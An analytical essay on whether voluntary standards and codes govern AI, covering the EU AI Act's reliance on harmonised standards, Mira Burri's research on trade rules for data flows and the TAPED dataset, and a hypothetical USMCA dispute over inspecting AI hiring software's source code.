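Thomas Burri's fifth heading is "Supersoft Law Will Govern Artificial Intelligence". He does not define "supersoft law". If it covers technical standards, codes of practice and ethical guidelines, the forecast is correct when these documents largely determine what developers do. It is wrong if binding laws determine that without relying on such documents.

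Many such documents exist. Pasqua's *Bridging Soft and Hard Law in AI Governance* lists the OECD's principles, a 2021 UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics, a G7 code of conduct for developers of advanced AI and ISO/IEC 42001. ISO/IEC 42001, from 2023, is the first international standard for how an organisation manages its AI systems. More than 40 countries have endorsed the OECD principles, and an OECD database lists over 900 national AI policies and initiatives.

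Those numbers show that voluntary principles are popular with governments, but a government can endorse a principle without changing what any company does. Pasqua himself considers weak enforcement the main limitation of soft law. The Partnership on AI, which large technology companies founded, publishes guidance on deploying AI models but has no power to supervise the companies that use them.

Johnson and Bowman (2021), in *A Survey of Instruments and Institutions Available for the Global Governance of AI*, explain why standards nevertheless appeal to regulators. Standards bodies can write and revise rules faster than governments, and companies may comply because it helps them trade or improves their reputation. But the process has democratic weaknesses. It can lack transparency, and some bodies charge fees that keep out people who cannot afford them.

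Johnson and Bowman also expected a treaty on AI to struggle, and thought a European framework convention now looked unlikely. But the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, soon produced one. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence opened for signature on 5 September 2024, and the United States, Britain and the EU signed it that day.

The convention requires states to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It binds states only once they ratify it, and it needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe members, to enter into force. It does not cover national defence, and it gives states some choice in how they apply it to private companies. Because its reach is modest, it does little to replace standards as a source of detailed rules.

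The EU AI Act is a much stronger challenge to the forecast. It applies directly to companies, and the most serious breaches carry fines of up to 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its bans on practices such as social scoring have applied since February 2025, and its duties for providers of general-purpose AI models since August 2025.

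China has binding rules on recommendation algorithms, generative AI services and the labelling of AI-generated content. Colorado and California have also passed AI statutes, although a US executive order of December 2025 seeks to limit such state laws. India and Australia still rely mainly on voluntary guidance, but supersoft law has not taken the place of statutes everywhere.

But the AI Act itself depends on standards. Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants, which the Act treats as high-risk. A voluntary standard would acquire legal effect in the following way:

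1. The Act requires the company to manage risks, make the system suitably accurate and allow for human oversight. It states these duties in general terms.
2. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies to work out the technical details.
3. If the Commission accepts the resulting standard, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. The document is then a "harmonised standard".
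4. A company that follows the standard benefits from a legal presumption that it meets the requirements the standard covers.
5. A company may ignore the standard, but it must then show by other means that it complies.

The standard remains voluntary, but most companies have a strong reason to follow it, because designing and defending their own method would cost more and carry more legal risk. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), a dispute over building materials, the EU's Court of Justice held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law. An international standard such as ISO/IEC 42001 would gain this status only if the European standards bodies adopted it or a version of it and the Commission published the reference.

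The Act uses a similar technique for general-purpose AI models. Independent experts wrote a code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Providers can sign it and use it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused. Meta still has to obey the Act, but it must show compliance in another way.

The clearest evidence of this dependence came in November 2025, when the Commission proposed delaying the duties for high-risk systems because standards bodies had fallen behind. Companies faced legal obligations without the technical detail they needed to meet them. The legislature still has formal authority, but it has handed much of the practical work to standards committees.

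Soft law also influences statutes. Pasqua traces the Act's requirements on transparency, accountability and fundamental rights back to ethics guidelines that an EU expert group published in 2019. Thomas Burri described this shift in the subtitle of his 2022 chapter on the Act, "Fuzzy Ethics Diffuse into Domestic Law and Sideline International Law". The subtitle is less favourable to international lawyers than his 2017 heading, since the ethical principles gain force by becoming domestic or EU law.

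The forecast about standards is most accurate for international law, where the documents that address AI in detail are still mostly voluntary. It is less accurate for a company in the EU, which faces fines under a statute even if a standard sets out how to comply. Thomas Burri was largely right if "govern" means supplying the detailed rules, but wrong about the EU and China if it means having the power to enforce them.

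## What Mira Burri found about data, AI and trade rules

Trade treaties already bind many governments on data and software. In 2017, when Thomas Burri was asking what AI meant for international law in general, Mira Burri was studying whether trade rules from the early 1990s still suited a data-driven economy. She concluded that the rules apply online but leave too many questions open, and that states were answering those questions in preferential trade agreements because the WTO could not.

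### The WTO rules and the data economy

The WTO's main agreements date from 1994 and cover goods, services and intellectual property. Their core principle is non-discrimination, which means that a member may not treat one foreign country's products worse than another's and, with some qualifications, may not treat foreign products worse than its own. Mira Burri (2017), in *The Governance of Data and Data Flows in Trade Agreements*, describes three ways trade rules affect data. They regulate the goods and services through which data crosses borders, they can require a state to change its domestic law, and they limit what its regulators may do. For example, a government that requires companies to store customer data on local servers (data localisation) may have to defend that requirement under trade law.

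The old rules have worked better than one might expect. In *US – Gambling*, Antigua's challenge to American restrictions on online betting, the WTO's adjudicators readily applied the services agreement to the internet. In *China – Audiovisual Products*, they found that a commitment on distribution can cover online as well as physical delivery. In a second article from 2017, *The Regulation of Data Flows Through Trade Agreements*, Mira Burri also considers the argument that law need not change with every invention. Broad principles might even work better than tailor-made rules, which often reflect what strong lobbies want.

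She nevertheless thinks the WTO has adapted too little, for two reasons. One is legal uncertainty about how to classify digital services. For example, a foreign online game could count as a computer service, a telecommunications service, entertainment or an audiovisual service. Nearly all WTO members have made far-reaching promises to admit foreign computer services, but many kept more freedom to restrict audiovisual services. A government's power to restrict the game therefore depends on how the game is classified, and WTO members have not agreed on that.

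Her other reason is that the hardest disputes are political. The United States and the EU disagree about privacy and culture, and Mira Burri argues that judges cannot replace a consensus among states. But she also called dispute settlement the WTO's "unrivalled advantage". That advantage has since shrunk because the United States blocked appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019.

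With the WTO deadlocked, the United States put digital rules into its own trade agreements from 2002 onwards, and other countries copied them. The most ambitious was the Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP), which twelve states signed in 2016. It protected the flow of data across borders, restricted data localisation and limited governments' power to demand source code, the human-readable instructions programmers write. Mira Burri calls the limits on source code demands "entirely novel". She also cites research finding that only about 26% of the language in the e-commerce chapter overlapped with earlier agreements. The United States withdrew in January 2017, but the other eleven states kept these rules in a successor agreement, the CPTPP.

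In the Georgetown article she is more reserved, describing the changes as incremental and finding no completely new template for governing digital trade. The two assessments are compatible, since states can write new clauses through the same process as before. Negotiators still met in secret, and the largest economies still had the most influence.

Mira Burri would have preferred rules for the whole WTO, because overlapping treaties fragment the law and can deepen inequality between countries. But she thought a global framework was politically unlikely and treated preferential agreements as a second-best solution that let states test rules before taking them to the WTO.

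Her October 2017 study for the European Parliament applied this thinking to the EU. The car suppliers' association CLEPA published a summary, *European Parliament – Study on disruptive technologies and their implications for trade*. According to the summary, cross-border data flows are critical to the digital economy, and the EU should be more proactive about them in trade negotiations. The summary treats digital technologies as one broad category and does not mention AI.

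### A dataset of treaty clauses

Mira Burri's articles from 2017 rest on a close reading of selected treaties and WTO rulings. She has since added a count of what hundreds of treaties contain. Mira Burri and Polanco (2020) introduced the dataset behind this count, TAPED (Trade Agreement Provisions on Electronic Commerce and Data), in *Digital Trade Provisions in Preferential Trade Agreements*.

The TAPED dataset is meant to cover every preferential trade agreement since 2000. Mira Burri and Vásquez Callo-Müller (2025) describe how it is built in *TAPED Codebook*. The team searches government websites and public databases, such as those of the WTO and the World Bank. It leaves out non-binding deals and agreements with no preferential trade component. The team has coded 130 items across the treaties. It looks for digital provisions throughout each text, because a rule on data can appear in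 a chapter on financial services.

For most items, the researchers enter 0 if the treaty has no such provision, 1 if it has a "soft" one and 2 if it has a "hard" one. A clause under which states "shall" allow data to cross borders would receive a 2. A clause under which they "shall endeavour" to avoid barriers would receive a 1, because they have promised only to try.

The September 2025 version of the dataset contains 477 agreements. Just over half of all preferential agreements since 2000 (247) have provisions on e-commerce or digital trade, and almost a third (149) have a whole chapter on it. These are not all current obligations, since 43 of the agreements in the dataset have ended or been replaced. The total rises to 489 if one includes the treaties by which new states join existing agreements. On the dataset's website, Burri and Vasquez Callo-Müller, in *TAPED*, give the coverage in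 September 2026 only as "more than 467".

Mira Burri, Vásquez Callo-Müller and Kugler (2024) found in *The Evolution of Digital Trade Law* that digital trade negotiations increased significantly between January 2020 and November 2023. They also found a sharp rise in "digital economy agreements", which are treaties that deal only with digital matters.

TAPED records only the texts of trade agreements, so it cannot show whether governments obey a clause or whether the clause increases trade. Mira Burri wrote in 2017 that there was too little data on the effects of trade rules, and counting clauses does not provide that data.

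The codes can also hide large differences between treaties. The CPTPP and the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership (RCEP), an Asia-Pacific agreement that includes China, both require governments to let business data cross borders, with exceptions for public policy. By the codebook's definitions, both therefore have a hard rule with exceptions. But under the CPTPP a restriction may go no further than its purpose requires, while RCEP lets the government imposing the restriction decide whether it is necessary. RCEP also excludes its e-commerce chapter from its dispute settlement procedure. TAPED has a separate item for dispute settlement, so users of the data should check it before treating a "hard" rule as enforceable.

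The dataset has a separate item for AI, which the researchers code for agreements signed after 2021. They look anywhere in the treaty for clauses on matters such as ethical frameworks for AI. An early example is in the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement, which Chile, New Zealand and Singapore signed in 2020. The three states "shall endeavour to promote" ethical and governance frameworks for AI, which is soft language under the codebook. The Asia Foundation's *Digital Trade Agreements in Asia and the Pacific* (2024) also describes AI governance as a recent, non-binding topic in the region's agreements, and contrasts it with binding rules such as the ban on data localisation.

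Clauses that mention AI are therefore close to what Thomas Burri probably meant by supersoft law, even though they appear in binding treaties. The trade rules with real force over AI are those on data flows and source code, which negotiators first wrote with ordinary software in mind.

### The WTO agreement on electronic commerce

By 2023 Mira Burri was more hopeful about the WTO. In *A WTO Agreement on Electronic Commerce* (2023), she described e-commerce as one of the very few areas of trade law in which states were willing to make new rules together. Some WTO members were negotiating an agreement among themselves, and she compared their proposals with the most advanced preferential agreements. Preferential agreements had created a new but fragmented framework for the data economy. She thought a WTO agreement could settle many open questions and make the law more certain and more equitable.

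The negotiators produced a text, but it is less ambitious than the best preferential agreements. In October 2023 the United States withdrew its support for proposals on data flows, data localisation and source code, because it wanted room for its own debate about regulating technology companies. Australia, Japan and Singapore, which led the talks, published the text in July 2024 without rules on any of the three. It covers more practical matters, such as electronic signatures, paperless trading and a ban on customs duties for electronic transmissions.

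The text can become part of WTO law only if all members agree, including those that took no part in the talks. Its supporters asked for it to be added in early 2025, but India and others objected. In a 2026 resolution, *Opportunities and challenges presented by a comprehensive artificial intelligence strategy*, the European Parliament called for a WTO working group on AI. It also asked the European Commission to ensure that any WTO text on e-commerce leaves governments enough freedom to regulate.

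These events fit Mira Burri's pessimism in 2017 better than her optimism in 2023. States agreed on the technical questions but not on data flows, where their views on privacy and security conflict. She returned to that conflict in 2025 in a review of legal scholar Neha Mishra's book on how to reconcile trade law with data governance (*Data governance and international trade law*).

### When a source code clause meets an AI inspection law

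An older digital trade rule can affect AI. Suppose Mexico passes a law on software that ranks job applicants. Before selling such software, a company must give a regulator the source code, so that inspectors can check it for discrimination. An American company objects, and the US government brings a case under the United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA), which took effect in 2020.

Article 19.16 of the USMCA bars a government from requiring "the transfer of, or access to, a source code of software" owned by a company from another member state as a condition for selling that software. The rule also covers "an algorithm expressed in that source code". Mexico's law makes access a condition of sale, so it conflicts with the rule unless an exception applies.

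The clause's own exception lets regulators and courts order a company to make its code available for "a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", provided that they guard against unauthorised disclosure. If a rejected applicant complained and Mexico's regulator demanded the code to investigate, the exception would apply.

The advance check is harder to defend. Mexico could argue that each product receives a specific inspection. The United States could reply that a demand on every seller is a general condition of sale, which the clause prohibits. The American reading seems stronger, because Mexico's would let a government avoid the rule by calling every demand an inspection.

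Mexico could then turn to the general exceptions, which the USMCA borrows from the WTO's services agreement. Among other things, they cover measures necessary to protect public order or to secure compliance with other laws. According to Mira Burri, the adjudicators in *US – Gambling* considered how important the protected interest was, how much the measure contributed to it and how far it restricted trade. Preventing discrimination in hiring is clearly important, but the United States might argue that Mexico could test the software on sample applications without seeing the code. The United States won with a similar argument in *China – Audiovisual Products* by showing that a less restrictive measure was available to China.

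Mexico would also have to apply its law fairly and not as disguised protectionism. The American gambling ban failed only this test. If Mexico exempted its own software companies from inspection, it would probably lose for the same reason.

A better-drafted law could avoid most of these problems. Under the EU AI Act, authorities can obtain a high-risk system's source code only if they make a reasoned request, need the code to assess compliance, and other checks have proved insufficient. A Mexican law that followed this model and protected trade secrets would fit much more easily within the USMCA's exception for specific inspections.

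The CPTPP's original clause is narrower in that it protects only mass-market software and does not cover software for critical infrastructure. But it is stricter in that it has no express exception for regulatory inspections, so a government that wanted to inspect mass-market hiring software would have to rely mainly on the general exceptions.

The clauses also fit modern AI poorly. A hiring system based on machine learning gets much of its behaviour from its weights, the numbers it learns from training data. The source code may show how developers trained the system without showing why it rejects certain applicants. An inspector might learn more from the weights, the training data or tests, and it is doubtful whether "source code" includes any of these. A regulator could therefore obtain some of the most useful evidence without breaching the clauses, although a company might argue that the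 weights express a protected algorithm.

Supporters of source code clauses want to protect trade secrets. A government could demand code as a condition of entering its market, then pass it to a local competitor or fail to keep it safe. *Economic Security and Digital Trade*, a report by Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), counts source code rules among the most important digital trade provisions and concludes that the EU and the United States could agree on binding ones.

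Critics worry that trade negotiators are limiting regulation before legislatures know what rules they need. *The Digital Trade Data Heist* (2026), published by the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, argues that agreements modelled on the USMCA restrict governments' ability to control data flows or require local storage. Meanwhile, governments are regulating data more, to protect privacy and security and to promote competition in AI. IViR's *Prospective Policy Study on Artificial Intelligence and EU Trade Policy*, written for the Dutch foreign ministry, called for open discussion of how the EU's e-commerce proposals would fit with its plans for governing AI.

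In the hiring case, the critics are right that software should be checked before it is sold. By the time a complaint leads to an investigation, an applicant may already have suffered discrimination, and a rejected applicant may never learn that software was responsible. The supporters have the better argument when they object to demands for code that come without confidentiality safeguards. Negotiators could meet both concerns by expressly allowing inspections before sale for high-risk uses and requiring regulators to keep the code secret.
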